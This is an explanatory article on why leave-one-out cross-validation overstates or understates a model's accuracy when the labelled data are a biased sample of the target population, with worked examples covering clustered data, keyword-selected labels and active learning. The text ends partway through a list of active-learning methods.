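# Why Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Overstates Accuracy When the Labelled Data Are a Biased Sample

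## What does leave-one-out cross-validation estimate?

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on new cases when the only data available are the examples used to build it. A model here is any rule that takes facts about a case (its inputs) and predicts an answer (its label), such as whether an email is spam. People build such models by running a learning algorithm on a labelled set, a collection of examples whose true answers they know. Scoring the model on those same examples would overstate its accuracy, since an algorithm that memorised them would get every one right. Cross-validation instead holds out some of the examples, trains on the rest and scores the result on the held-out ones. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) holds out one example at a time.

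### The procedure on six emails

To illustrate LOO, suppose the labelled set is six emails, and the only input is the number of links in each. The emails with 0 or 1 links are genuine, and those with 3, 6, 7 or 9 links are spam. The learning algorithm gives a new email the label of the labelled email with the closest link count.

1. Set aside the email with 0 links. The closest of the other five has 1 link and is genuine, so the prediction is "genuine", which is right.
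2. Put it back and set aside the email with 1 link. Its closest neighbour has 0 links, and the prediction is right again.
3. Do the same with the 3-link email. The 1-link email is two links away and the 6-link email three, so the prediction is "genuine", which is wrong.
4. Take the 6-, 7- and 9-link emails in turn. Each has spam as its nearest neighbour, and all three predictions are right.
5. Average the scores: five out of six, or 83%.

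In symbols, with n labelled examples, xⱼ for the inputs of example j, yⱼ for its true label and f₋ⱼ for the model trained on everything except example j:

LOO = (1/n) × Σⱼ A(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ)

where A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Afterwards the analyst normally trains once more, on all six emails, and puts that model to use. As Berrar (2024) points out in *Cross-validation*, nobody can cross-validate this final model, because no labelled example remains outside it. The 83% belongs to six slightly different models that nobody will ever deploy.

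k-fold cross-validation is the coarser relative. It cuts the labelled set at random into k parts, or folds, and holds out each fold in turn; LOO is the case k = n. With three folds of two emails, the result depends on the cut. Pair 0 with 6, 1 with 7 and 3 with 9, and the score is again five out of six. Put 0 and 1 in the same fold, 3 with 6 and 7 with 9, and it drops to three out of six, since holding out both genuine emails leaves the algorithm nothing but spam to learn from.

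People like LOO when labels are scarce because it holds out only one example at a time. Each label may require a biopsy or an hour of an expert's time, and a study of sixty patients can't easily spare twelve of them for testing. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) give this as the reason for using LOO on small datasets. LOO requires n separate training runs, which are slow on large datasets but quick on small ones.

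O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, find that LOO's estimate tends to vary less from one sample to the next than estimates with fewer folds. Textbooks usually warn of the opposite, as does Berrar, because any two of LOO's training sets are nearly identical and its scores should therefore move together. O'Connell and Speiser derive an exact formula for the variance of cross-validation estimates and find that, to leading order, this overlap adds the same amount whatever the number of folds. The remaining variance tends to be lower for LOO because LOO doesn't split the data at random. In their simulation with 250 examples, the variance of the estimated squared error fell steadily from two folds to five, to ten, to LOO. The result requires that the estimate not get noisier as the training sets grow. They expect ordinary learning algorithms to meet this condition,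 though they also give examples that do not.

### Why the estimate is nearly unbiased

LOO estimates the average accuracy of a model trained on n−1 random draws from P, the distribution that the labelled examples come from, and tested on a fresh draw from P. It estimates this in the sense that, over many repetitions with a new labelled set each time, the LOO scores average out to that accuracy.

Because the examples are independent draws from P, a held-out example is like a new case from P to the model trained on the others. The model's score on it is 0 or 1, and the expected value of that score is the expected accuracy of a model trained on n−1 draws and tested on a new one. The same is true for every other example. The leave-one-out estimate is the average of these n scores, so it has the same expected value, even if the scores are correlated. The overlap between training sets can therefore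 affect only the spread of the estimate.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, credit the result to Luntz and Brailovsky (1969) and prove a more general version. Their proof assumes nothing about the type of model, how it learns or how error is measured.

LOO trains each model on n−1 examples, while the deployed model trains on all n. More data usually help, so this difference should make LOO's accuracy estimate slightly low. The gap is smaller than for k-fold cross-validation. With 100 examples, for instance, LOO trains on 99 and ten-fold trains on 90. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that for a model with a fixed number of parameters, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which makes it negligible beside the random error. If the number of inputs grows with the number of examples, a fixed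 number of folds can leave a gap however large n becomes, and the remedy is to use more folds.

Two limits on the result are worth knowing, because neither has anything to do with biased labelling and both can look like it.

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) estimates an average error over training sets, whereas the person deploying a model cares about the error of that one model. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise and fixed inputs, both LOO and k-fold estimates are statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. A labelled set that happens to produce an unusually bad model therefore does not tend to produce an unusually bad score. The usual confidence intervals also understate how far off the estimate can be. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 inputs, intervals from ten-fold cross-validation that should have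 missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Such misses go in both directions and shrink as the labelled set grows, whereas the error from drawing the labelled set from the wrong distribution generally goes in one direction and does not shrink.

The argument also covers only scores that average over single examples, as accuracy does. Some popular measures compare examples with one another. The AUROC, for instance, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Computing it under LOO means pooling predictions from n different models, and Austin and colleagues show that this biases the result. Removing a positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the remaining data, and removing a negative one slightly raises it. A model's predictions tend towards the average of its training labels, so each held-out positive gets a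 score that is a little too low and each held-out negative one that is a little too high. On pure noise, where a fair AUROC is 0.5, logistic regression under LOO averaged 0.23. R², the share of variance that a regression model explains, is biased in the same way. This bias makes models look worse than they are, even on a random sample.

### From the labelled set to the target population

LOO estimates accuracy on P, which need not be the distribution the model will face in use. Let Q be the distribution of the target population, the cases on which the model will be used. Reading the LOO score as accuracy on Q requires the further assumption that a held-out example can stand in for a future case, that is, that P = Q. Berrar states this assumption explicitly, as the condition that the labelled data are a random sample from the population of interest, but most users of LOO make it without saying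 so. Sugiyama and colleagues note that LOO is nearly unbiased if the two input distributions match, but not if they differ.

What links P to Q is the process that decides which cases get labels. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, describes it by attaching to every case in the population a marker s, equal to 1 if the case enters the labelled set and 0 if it does not. The selection probability, π(x, y), is the chance that a case with inputs x and true label y has s = 1. Then

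P(x, y) = Q(x, y) × π(x, y) / π̄

where π̄ is the share of the whole population that gets selected. (The notation P and Q follows Fan and Davidson (2006), in *ReverseTesting*, who leave out the division by π̄; without it the probabilities do not add up to one.) Cases with an above-average chance of selection are more common in the labelled set than in the population, and the rest are rarer. In one of Zadrozny's examples, which uses records of donors to a charity, the selection probability is 0.3 for people in the lower income bands and 0.9 for those in the higher ones, with 0.6 overall. Lower-income donors are therefore half as common in P as in Q, and higher-income donors one and a half times as common. Since richer people gave more, the average donation in the selected sample came out too high.

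The overstatement is the LOO estimate minus the model's true accuracy on Q. Whether LOO overstates accuracy, and whether anyone can correct the error, depends largely on what determines π. Zadrozny distinguishes four kinds of selection, and Fan and Davidson restate them.

If π is the same for every case, selection doesn't depend on anything about the case, so P equals Q. This happens when a company picks customer records uniformly at random and finds the true answer for each one. Even if the labelled set is small, LOO then estimates accuracy on the whole population, as people usually assume it does.

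Selection on inputs occurs, for example, when a company mails a marketing offer to customers it chose by profile, such as age and past purchases. It chose them before it knew how anyone would respond, and it has responses only from them. Among customers with the same profile, those who got the offer are still a fair sample, so the relation between profile and response is the same in P and Q, and only the mix of profiles differs. This is also called covariate shift, which Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) define in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* as a change in the distribution of inputs that does not change the distribution of outputs given inputs.

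Zadrozny considers this the most important kind in practice, but it requires the inputs to include every variable that affected selection, which is a demanding condition. For a model that predicts the side effects of a treatment, the inputs must include everything the doctors looked at when they decided whom to treat, even if it has no direct bearing on side effects.

Selection on inputs sometimes does no harm to learning, because it leaves the relation the model has to learn intact. Zadrozny generated 1,000 points and kept some of them with a probability that rose with the input. Logistic regressions fitted to the full set and the selected set gave the same curve. Selection still affects evaluation, because accuracy is an average over all the inputs and changes with their mix even if the model stays the same. In Fan and Davidson's tests of LOO, accuracy changed by as much as 21 percentage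 points. An analyst who knows π(x) can in principle reweight the test scores to correct for the change in mix.

An income survey selects on the label if people with high incomes are less likely to answer. Suppose that half of all people with a certain job, age and home town earn above some threshold, and that the high earners answer with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.4. Among respondents with that profile, only a third are high earners. The labelled set is therefore wrong about that profile, and LOO does not reveal the error because the held-out respondents come from the same survey. Selection has changed the proportions of high and low earners, but the high earners who answer are still typical of high earners in general. Zadrozny notes that methods exist for correcting such a change in proportions.

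Selection on both inputs and label is the hardest kind. Fan and Davidson list loan approval among the areas where labelled data are biased. A lender finds out who repays only among the applicants it approved. Suppose its loan officers relied on both the application form and an unrecorded but informative impression from the interview. Then approved applicants repay more often than rejected applicants with identical forms would have. A model trained on the approved loans learns a repayment rate that is too high for everyone, and LOO misses the error because it tests the model only on other approved loans. Zadrozny concludes that nobody can hope to learn the right relation from such a sample without a record of the variables that drove selection, for rejected as well as approved cases.

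The loan example also shows that the kind of selection depends on how cases come to be labelled, not on the application area. If the lender had approved people strictly by a formula applied to the form, the same loan book would be a case of selection on inputs. When hidden impressions or the answer itself affect which cases get labelled, as in the interview and the income survey, the selection is label-dependent, meaning that the chance of getting a label varies with the true answer even among cases with the same inputs.

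### Two other problems that go by the name of selection bias

Researchers also use "selection bias" for two mistakes in running cross-validation, and both of them inflate the score as well. Berrar describes them.

The first mistake is to choose the inputs using the full labelled set before cross-validating. Suppose an analyst has 50 patients and 10,000 gene measurements, none of which is related to the disease. Some genes will match the diagnosis fairly well by chance. If the analyst picks the twenty best matches using all 50 patients before running LOO, each held-out patient has already helped to pick the genes, so the model will seem to predict the disease even though it has no information about it. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the genes again in every round, using only the patients who are not held out.

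Choosing an algorithm's settings, such as how many neighbours to consult, can bias the estimate in the same way. If the analyst tries several values and reports the best cross-validated score, that score is optimistic because the chosen value did best partly by luck on those particular examples. Nested cross-validation deals with this by running a second cross-validation inside each training set to choose the setting, so the outer held-out examples play no part in the choice. Berrar cites work by Wainer and Cawley which found that the simpler, non-nested procedure is often good enough in practice.

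Both mistakes can happen with a random sample, and both can be fixed without new data. Neither is true of biased labelling. An analyst can choose inputs and settings inside every fold, make no errors, and still report an accuracy that is wrong for the target population, because the outermost held-out examples are also drawn from P.

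## Why does biased labelling push the estimate above the true accuracy?

Testing a model on cases from P instead of Q can make its accuracy look higher or lower than it is. The direction and size of the error depend on how a case's chance of being labelled relates to whether the model predicts it correctly. For any one model, this relation is exact.

### The covariance identity

Take a single fixed model, such as the one the analyst will deploy. For every case in the target population, let c be 1 if the model predicts the case correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let π be the case's selection probability. Write E for an average over the whole target population Q. The true accuracy is then

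accuracy on Q = E[c]

Since P(x, y) = Q(x, y) × π(x, y) / π̄, accuracy on P is also an average of c, except that each case counts according to its chance of getting a label:

accuracy on P = E[π × c] / π̄

Because π̄ is the average of π, or E[π], subtracting the true accuracy gives

accuracy on P − accuracy on Q = (E[π × c] − E[π] × E[c]) / π̄ = Cov(π, c) / π̄

The expression in brackets is the covariance of π and c, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero when they have no linear relation.

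Accuracy on the labelled set is too high when the model is right more often on cases that are more likely to be labelled. If a case's chance of being labelled is unrelated to whether the model gets it right, the covariance is zero, and even a very lopsided labelled set gives the correct accuracy. Only the relative chances of being labelled matter, because doubling every π doubles both the covariance and π̄, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

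On average, the LOO score equals the accuracy of a model trained on one fewer label, measured on the distribution P of the labelled data. Apart from that small difference and random error, LOO overstates the true accuracy by Cov(π, c) / π̄, where π is the probability that a point is labelled, c is the probability that the model classifies it correctly, and π̄ is the population average of π. This quantity is positive when the model tends to be more accurate on the points that are more likely to be labelled.

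The identity comes from survey statistics. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, adapts it from work by Hartley and Ross (1954) and uses it to study how far a poll's average lies from the population's. If the quantity polled is "the model predicted this case correctly", his formula gives the error in an accuracy estimate. He replaces the selection probability with a plain record of who ended up in the data, 1 or 0, so his version holds exactly for any single dataset, however it came about. He then splits the error into three factors:

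error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity measured. For accuracy, σ is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a case being in the data and the model predicting it correctly, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of N cases, or 0.001 for a population of a million.

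We can't calculate ρ from the labelled set alone. As Meng points out, the variable for "is in the sample" equals 1 for every case in the sample, so we can't compute its correlation with anything else. If we could, the formula would give the error, and we could subtract it without knowing how the sample arose. LOO has the same limitation, because it holds out only labelled examples.

### When easy cases get most of the labels

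Suppose a model gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard cases right. Suppose also that the target population is half easy and half hard, but nine in ten labelled examples are easy.

| Kind of case | Share of target population | Share of labelled set | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 60% |

LOO gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. The true accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, so LOO overstates it by 14 percentage points.

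The identity gives the same figure. Say that 1% of the population gets a label. For easy cases to make up 90% of the labelled set, their selection probability must be 1.8%, against 0.2% for hard ones. Then

E[π × c] = ½ × 0.018 × 0.95 + ½ × 0.002 × 0.60 = 0.00915

E[π] × E[c] = 0.01 × 0.775 = 0.00775

and the difference, 0.0014, divided by π̄ = 0.01 is 0.14. In Meng's version, ρ works out at only 0.034. In most research a correlation that weak would pass for no relation at all. It produces a 14-point error here because, with only 1% of the population labelled, the factor √((1 − f)/f) is almost 10.

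*Representation Matters* (2021) expresses a model's error on a population as a weighted average of its errors on the groups within it. In this example, the model's score on each kind of case is correct, and only the weights are wrong.

A better learning algorithm would not remove the problem. Fan and Davidson illustrate this with a learner that has found the exact relation between inputs and answers, yet still faces uncertain cases. If 60% of loan applicants who give the same answers on their forms repay, the best possible prediction for them is right 60% of the time. The best achievable accuracy is an average of these limits, and LOO averages them over P, although the deployed model will face Q.

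*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes the same danger in deployed systems, where a model can do much worse than its test score if its errors concentrate in regions that are more common in use than in the test data. It also says that in many settings an earlier decision determined which cases got a label, as in the loan example. Those decisions often favour clear cases. For example, an annotator who is allowed to skip unclear images will produce a labelled set of clear ones.

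### Why training creates the link

So far we have assumed that the labelled cases are the easy ones only by chance. If difficulty and labelling were unrelated, the covariance would be as likely to be negative as positive. Training makes a positive covariance more likely because it fits the model to the labelled cases.

Suppose a learning algorithm can choose between only two rules for predicting which customers will buy. Rule A is right for 95% of town customers and 60% of country customers, and rule B is right for 60% of town customers and 95% of country customers. The target population is half town and half country, so each rule's true accuracy is 77.5%. If 90% of the labels come from towns, rule A scores 91.5% on the labelled set and rule B scores 63.5%, so the algorithm picks A and the LOO estimate is 91.5%. If 90% of the labels came from the country, the algorithm would pick B and the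 estimate would again be 91.5%. Neither kind of customer is inherently harder to predict, so the chosen rule does better on one kind only because that kind supplied most of the labels.

Real algorithms choose among far more rules, but ordinary training works much the same way. It minimises the average error over the labelled examples, so a kind of case that is nine times as common among them counts nine times as much. Sugiyama and colleagues note that this stops mattering with enough data if the model can represent the true relation, because training finds it anyway. Otherwise, training produces a compromise that fits P rather than Q.

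They illustrate this by fitting a straight line to a wavy curve. The 150 labelled points cluster around x = 1, where the curve is falling, and the target points cluster around x = 2, where it is rising. A line that fits the labelled points well therefore slopes the wrong way for the target. The fitting method had a setting that shifted the line's emphasis towards the target region. When they chose this setting by ordinary cross-validation, the mean squared error on target points averaged 0.356, because the procedure selected lines that fit the labelled region. The best setting gave 0.069, barely above the 0.0625 due to noise.

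A very flexible model can fit one region without sacrificing another, but it still has less to learn from where labels are sparse, so it should tend to make more mistakes there. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tested this by taking models trained on a random subset of the data, training them further on sets with different shares of each subgroup, and recording how each subgroup's performance changed with its share. The usual explanations, including the idea that an under-represented subgroup benefits from a larger share, did not reliably account for the results. Some subgroups may therefore lose little from being rare in the labelled set, in which case this source of overstatement is weak. Selection that favours intrinsically hard cases can even outweigh it and make the estimate too low.

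### Near relatives in the labelled set

In the easy and hard example, LOO correctly measured accuracy on each kind of case. It cannot do even that when the labelled examples are closely related to one another.

Suppose the target population consists of 100 equal-sized clusters, such as patients with many scans each or fields with many soil samples. All members of a cluster have the same label, and a coin toss decided which, so about half the clusters have each label. Members of a cluster are much more similar to one another than to anything outside it. The model is a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the most similar labelled example.

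If we label ten members of each of five clusters, we have 50 labelled examples. When LOO holds one out, the other nine from its cluster remain in the training set. The nearest neighbour is one of them, and the prediction is right. This happens all 50 times, so LOO estimates the accuracy at 100%.

In the target population, only 5% of cases belong to a labelled cluster, and the model gets those right. For the other 95%, the nearest labelled example comes from an unrelated cluster, so its label is right half the time. The true accuracy is therefore 5% + 0.5 × 95% = 52.5%.

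If the 50 labels are instead drawn at random from the whole population, the chance that a new case shares a cluster with at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. True accuracy is then 39.5% + 0.5 × 60.5%, about 70%. A held-out example has only 49 others that might share its cluster, so its chance is 38.9% and the LOO estimate is about 69%. The clusters are as tight as before, but the estimate is almost exactly right. Examples from the same cluster inflate the score only when held-out examples have more of them in the training set than future cases will. An analyst who used LOO scores to choose between the two ways of collecting labels would pick the worse one, because the biased sample scores 100% and the random sample scores 69%.

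The five-cluster example also fits the covariance identity once the five clusters are fixed. Members of those clusters then have 20 times the average selection probability, and everyone else has none. The model is right on all the cases that can get labels and on 52.5% of the population, and the gap of 47.5 points is Cov(π, c) / π̄. If somebody picked the clusters at random, every case had the same chance of getting a label beforehand, so the covariance calculated from those earlier probabilities would be zero. LOO's guarantee still doesn't apply, because it requires independent draws from Q and the fifty labels are not independent.

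Holding out one point cannot expose the problem because its nine relatives stay in the training data and make it easy to predict. The scores are all perfect, so they don't reveal the problem either.

k-fold cross-validation on random folds does little better. With ten folds of five examples, no fold can contain all ten members of a cluster, so every held-out example still has at least five relatives in the training set and the score is 100%. With five folds of ten, a fold could in principle consist of exactly one cluster, but the odds are about one in 400 million. Even cutting the labelled set into two random halves puts a whole cluster on one side only about once in 300 tries. Exposing the problem takes a split that removes all the relatives together, as group hold-out does.

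Mapmakers often face this mismatch because nearby places tend to be alike and field samples tend to be clumped. In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) compare the distances from held-out samples to their nearest training samples with the distances from map locations to their nearest training samples. They simulated forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin and sampled it in several ways. When the samples were spread at random, the two sets of distances matched. In every other design, random folds left held-out samples much closer to the training data than the map's locations were, and cross-validation on those folds tended to overestimate the map's accuracy.

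Recordings of people have the same structure. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compares ways of splitting the data for four neural networks that classify EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Each person contributes many short samples. Splitting the samples at random gave much more optimistic results than keeping each person's samples together, especially when the task was to detect disease. A network can do well on the random split partly by recognising the person, which doesn't help with a new patient.

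Exact or near copies are the extreme case. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from American tobacco companies, used to test programs that sort documents into 16 types. It found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Models trained on the collection were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate when tested only on pages without such a copy. Those pages don't seem to be harder for image classifiers, since five that had never trained on the collection scored about the same on them as on the full test set, or slightly better. Four language models that read the pages' text scored between 2.6 points lower and 0.3 points higher on them than on the full test set, so the pages may be a little harder for some text-based methods.

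Examples from one source can be related without looking alike. Some 92% of the pages in the collection have an identification code from the lawsuits that made the documents public. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of the codes alone, and it identified the document type 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The codes reflect a page's place in the archive, and neighbouring pages are often of the same type. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of one leading model, Donut, dropped from 95.2% to 84.2%. Under any split of the collection, including LOO, a model can score higher by using the codes, although they are useless for documents from elsewhere.

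Labels from the same source can also share mistakes. Larson and Leach corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages. On three quarters of them, a model trained on the uncorrected labels predicted the original, wrong label, and the uncorrected test had counted these predictions as correct.

### When the answer affects who gets a label

Suppose a team wants a filter for harmful messages. Harmful messages are rare, so the team searches for a keyword that half of them contain and stops when it has found 100 harmful ones. It then adds 100 benign messages chosen at random. Only 5% of benign messages contain the keyword.

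Every harmful message in the labelled set contains the keyword, because the team used the keyword to find them. Five of the benign messages also contain it. Almost any learning algorithm will therefore learn the rule "keyword means harmful". Holding out one message doesn't change the rule, so LOO counts all 100 harmful messages and 95 of the benign ones as correctly classified, for an estimated accuracy of 97.5%.

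In the target population, the rule catches only the half of harmful messages that contain the keyword, and it classifies about 95% of benign messages correctly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and benign messages, is therefore 72.5%. Balanced accuracy in the labelled set is 97.5%, which overstates the true figure by 25 points.

Among harmful messages, those with the keyword have twice the average selection probability and the rest have zero. The rule is right about exactly those with the keyword, so the covariance between selection probability and correctness, divided by the average selection probability, is 0.5. By the identity, the estimate is therefore 50 points too high on harmful messages. Selection is random among benign messages, so the error there is zero. Averaging the two gives an overall error of 25 points.

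Balanced accuracy matters here because ordinary accuracy would hide most of the drop in performance. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful. Out of 10,000 messages, the rule is right about 50 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,405 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its ordinary accuracy is 94.6%, which is not far below 97.5%, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99%.

This is label-dependent selection, because harmful messages can enter the labelled set only if they contain the keyword, while benign messages can enter without it. Among messages containing the keyword, 95% are harmful in the labelled set (100 out of 105), but only 9% are in the target population (50 out of 545). Among messages without the keyword, none are harmful in the labelled set, but 50 of every 9,455 are in the population. Reweighting messages by whether they contain the keyword would not help, because the labelled set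 has no harmful messages without the keyword to weight.

A model that used every word in a message might learn other signs of harm from the 100 examples and so catch some harmful messages without the keyword, or it might miss them all. LOO can't show which, because the labelled data contain no harmful message without the keyword to test the model on.

This kind of selection can arise without a deliberate search, as it did in the income survey. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes an analysis of volunteering in the United States that used a survey of people who had already answered an earlier survey with a supplement on volunteering. People who did volunteer work were more likely to respond, so surveys with low response rates tended to contain too many volunteers. The difference persisted within demographic subgroups, so standard statistical adjustments could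 not remove it.

A biased test set can reverse the apparent direction of a model's errors as well as distort its score. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) studies short-range rain forecasting, where researchers often select wet episodes because most of the record is dry. It evaluates the same model on two test sets, one sampled uniformly and one in which rainier cases were more likely to be selected. The model seemed to predict too little rain at every intensity on the rainy set, but predicted too much light rain on the uniform set. The bias statistic changed sign, from +0.260 to −0.065, and both values were clearly different from zero. Selecting cases because heavy rain followed makes any given forecast look too dry, so a forecaster who trusted the rainy test set would adjust the model in the wrong direction.

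### Why more labels from the same source do not help

Error bars reflect how much an estimate would vary if one repeated the same kind of sampling. They do not include the covariance term, which is the same in every repetition. In the easy and hard example, suppose the model's accuracy on each kind of case stays fixed while the number of labels grows. The usual 95% interval, centred on LOO's average estimate, narrows like this:

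| Labels | LOO estimate | 95% interval | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.5% | 86.0% to 97.0% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 91.5% | 89.8% to 93.2% | 77.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.5% | 91.0% to 92.0% | 77.5% |

The true accuracy is about five standard errors below the estimate with 100 labels and about fifty below with 10,000. At 10,000 labels, the analyst has a half-point margin of error on a figure that is 14 points too high. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the big data paradox.

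He measures the loss by an effective sample size, the number of random cases that would give an equally large typical error. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this differs from the older quantity of the same name, which allows for the extra noise from unequal weights but ignores selection bias. In the easy and hard example, the effective sample size is about nine. Testing the model on nine randomly chosen target cases would typically give an estimate that was also off by 14 points, but the error bar would be wide enough to show how uncertain the estimate was.

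Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election, where he estimates ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, an estimate based on the answers of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares 2021 vaccination surveys in India with official records, which supplied the true figures. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 37% on average. A smaller survey, with about 2,700 respondents, was off by 14%.

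Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, find the same pattern in the grading of AI systems. They note that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. They took a dataset in which users had rated every chatbot response from 1 to 100, so the true average was known, and made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. At a budget of 5% of the responses, the correlation between being in the sample and the rating was about 0.03 in size, close to the 0.034 of the easy and hard example. Oversampling rejected responses pulled the estimate down here, because people reject responses they dislike. The bias remained as the budget grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

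Extra labels reduce the error only if they come from parts of the population that the existing labels don't cover. In the cluster example, 5,000 more labels from the same five clusters would leave the LOO estimate at 100% and the true accuracy at 52.5%. One label from each of the other 95 clusters would raise the true accuracy to 100%, but the LOO estimate would fall to about 67%, because holding out any of these new examples leaves no other example from its cluster in the training set.

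## Can the estimate be too low instead?

The LOO estimate is too low when the model does worse on the cases that are more likely to be labelled, which makes the covariance between labelling and correctness negative. The earlier model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and the population has equal numbers of each. If nine in ten labels went to hard cases, LOO would give 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%, which is 14 points below the true accuracy of 77.5%.

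In *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) found that cross-validation could err in either direction on one small problem. Each case is a single number from one of two equally common classes, whose values are normally distributed around −1.5 and 1.5. The best possible rule splits the classes at 0 and is right 93% of the time. Kottke and colleagues drew 30 labelled cases from two narrow clusters, one on each side of 0, and varied the clusters' distance from 0. Three-fold cross-validation strongly understated the model's accuracy when the clusters were close to 0 and tended to overstate it when they were far away.

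This happens because, under the normal curves, a case at 0.25 belongs to the class on its side of the boundary only 68% of the time, compared with 99% for a case at 1.5. The relation between value and class was the same in every sample, so this is selection on inputs. Whether the estimate was too high or too low depended only on how far the labelled cases were from the boundary. Chance can still hide the error in any one sample. In one run with 50 labels far from the boundary, three cases from one class fell in the other's cluster, and cross-validation gave about 94%, close to the best achievable accuracy.

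### Active learning

In active learning, people deliberately concentrate labels on hard cases. They use the model being trained to help choose which cases to label next, hoping to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. Active learning suits problems where unlabelled cases are plentiful and labels are expensive.

According to *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026), the most popular way to choose from a fixed pool of unlabelled cases is uncertainty sampling. The analyst labels a small random sample, trains a model on it and uses the model to assign a probability to each possible answer for every case left in the pool. The analyst then labels the cases whose most probable answer has the lowest probability. An email that the model rates 51% likely to be spam is labelled before one rated 98%, because its label is more likely to change the model. The analyst retrains the model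 and repeats the process until the labelling budget runs out.

Uncertainty sampling makes the labelled set hard almost by definition. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, so that predictions made with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Suppose also that it is 95% confident about 80% of the pool and 60% confident about the rest. Its accuracy on the pool is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. Uncertainty sampling takes its labels from the 60% group, where the model is right 60% of the time. If more labels don't change the model much, a LOO estimate from this labelled set would be about 28 points too low.

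The underestimate is smaller if the model is confidently wrong about part of the pool. Kottke and colleagues note that uncertainty sampling can leave whole regions unexplored because the model is never uncertain there. Suppose that a tenth of the pool lies in such a region, that it comes out of the 95% group, and that the model is right there only 10% of the time. True accuracy falls to 79.5%, and an estimate of 60% is then 19.5 points too low. In this example, the region would have to cover about a third of the pool before the estimate became too high. So uncertainty sampling usually makes the estimate too low, but this isn't guaranteed.

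In the early 2000s, Baram, El-Yaniv and Luz found that LOO error estimates computed on labels chosen by uncertainty sampling were highly biased compared with estimates from a random sample.

A decade later, Ali, Caruana and Kapoor (2014), in *Active Learning with Model Selection*, took that finding as a reason not to choose between models on actively chosen labels. Oversampling hard cases lowers some models' scores more than others, so it can change which model scores best. Suppose model A gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right, model B gets 90% and 65%, and 80% of the target population is easy. A's true accuracy is 88% and B's is 85%. On a labelled set that is 90% hard, A scores 63.5% and B scores 67.5%, so the analyst picks B, the less accurate model.

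Ali and colleagues' method divides the labelling budget between training and choosing among the candidate models. At each step it estimates how much the next label would help with each. If the label would help training more, the method labels the most useful case it can find. If it would help model choice more, the method labels a random case from the pool and adds it to the validation set. In preliminary experiments, Ali and colleagues also tried putting the most useful case into the validation set, but this biased the set. Over six datasets the method used about a third of its labels for validation, a share that was not fixed in advance.

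They compared the methods by the average area under the learning curve, which is higher when a method reaches high accuracy early. Their method averaged 0.70. A committee of models that used cross-validation on its actively chosen labels averaged 0.59, and uncertainty sampling given the best settings in advance averaged 0.72. Biased validation may account for only part of the gap between 0.70 and 0.59, because the two methods also chose different cases to train on. Labelling cases at random and using ordinary cross-validation, which has no selection bias, averaged only 0.58, so unbiased validation labels were evidently not enough without well-chosen training labels.

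### Cross-validation on actively chosen images

Kanebako (2024), in *Critical Gap Between Generalization Error and Empirical Error in Active Learning*, measured the understatement on images. Researchers usually test active learning on a large labelled test set, but few people who need active learning would have one, and anyone with 10,000 spare labelled images would do better to train on them. A realistic user has only the actively chosen labels and would cross-validate on those.

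The experiment used three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 50,000 training images each, and SVHN has 73,257 training images of digits. The model was ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network. Each run began with labels for a random 10% of the training images and added another 10% at a time until half had labels. Kanebako compared six ways of choosing the images:

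- Least confidence is the uncertainty sampling described above.
- Entropy picks images for which the model spreads its probabilities most evenly over the classes.
- BALD runs the network five times with random parts of its last layers switched off, and looks for images where the runs give confident but conflicting answers.
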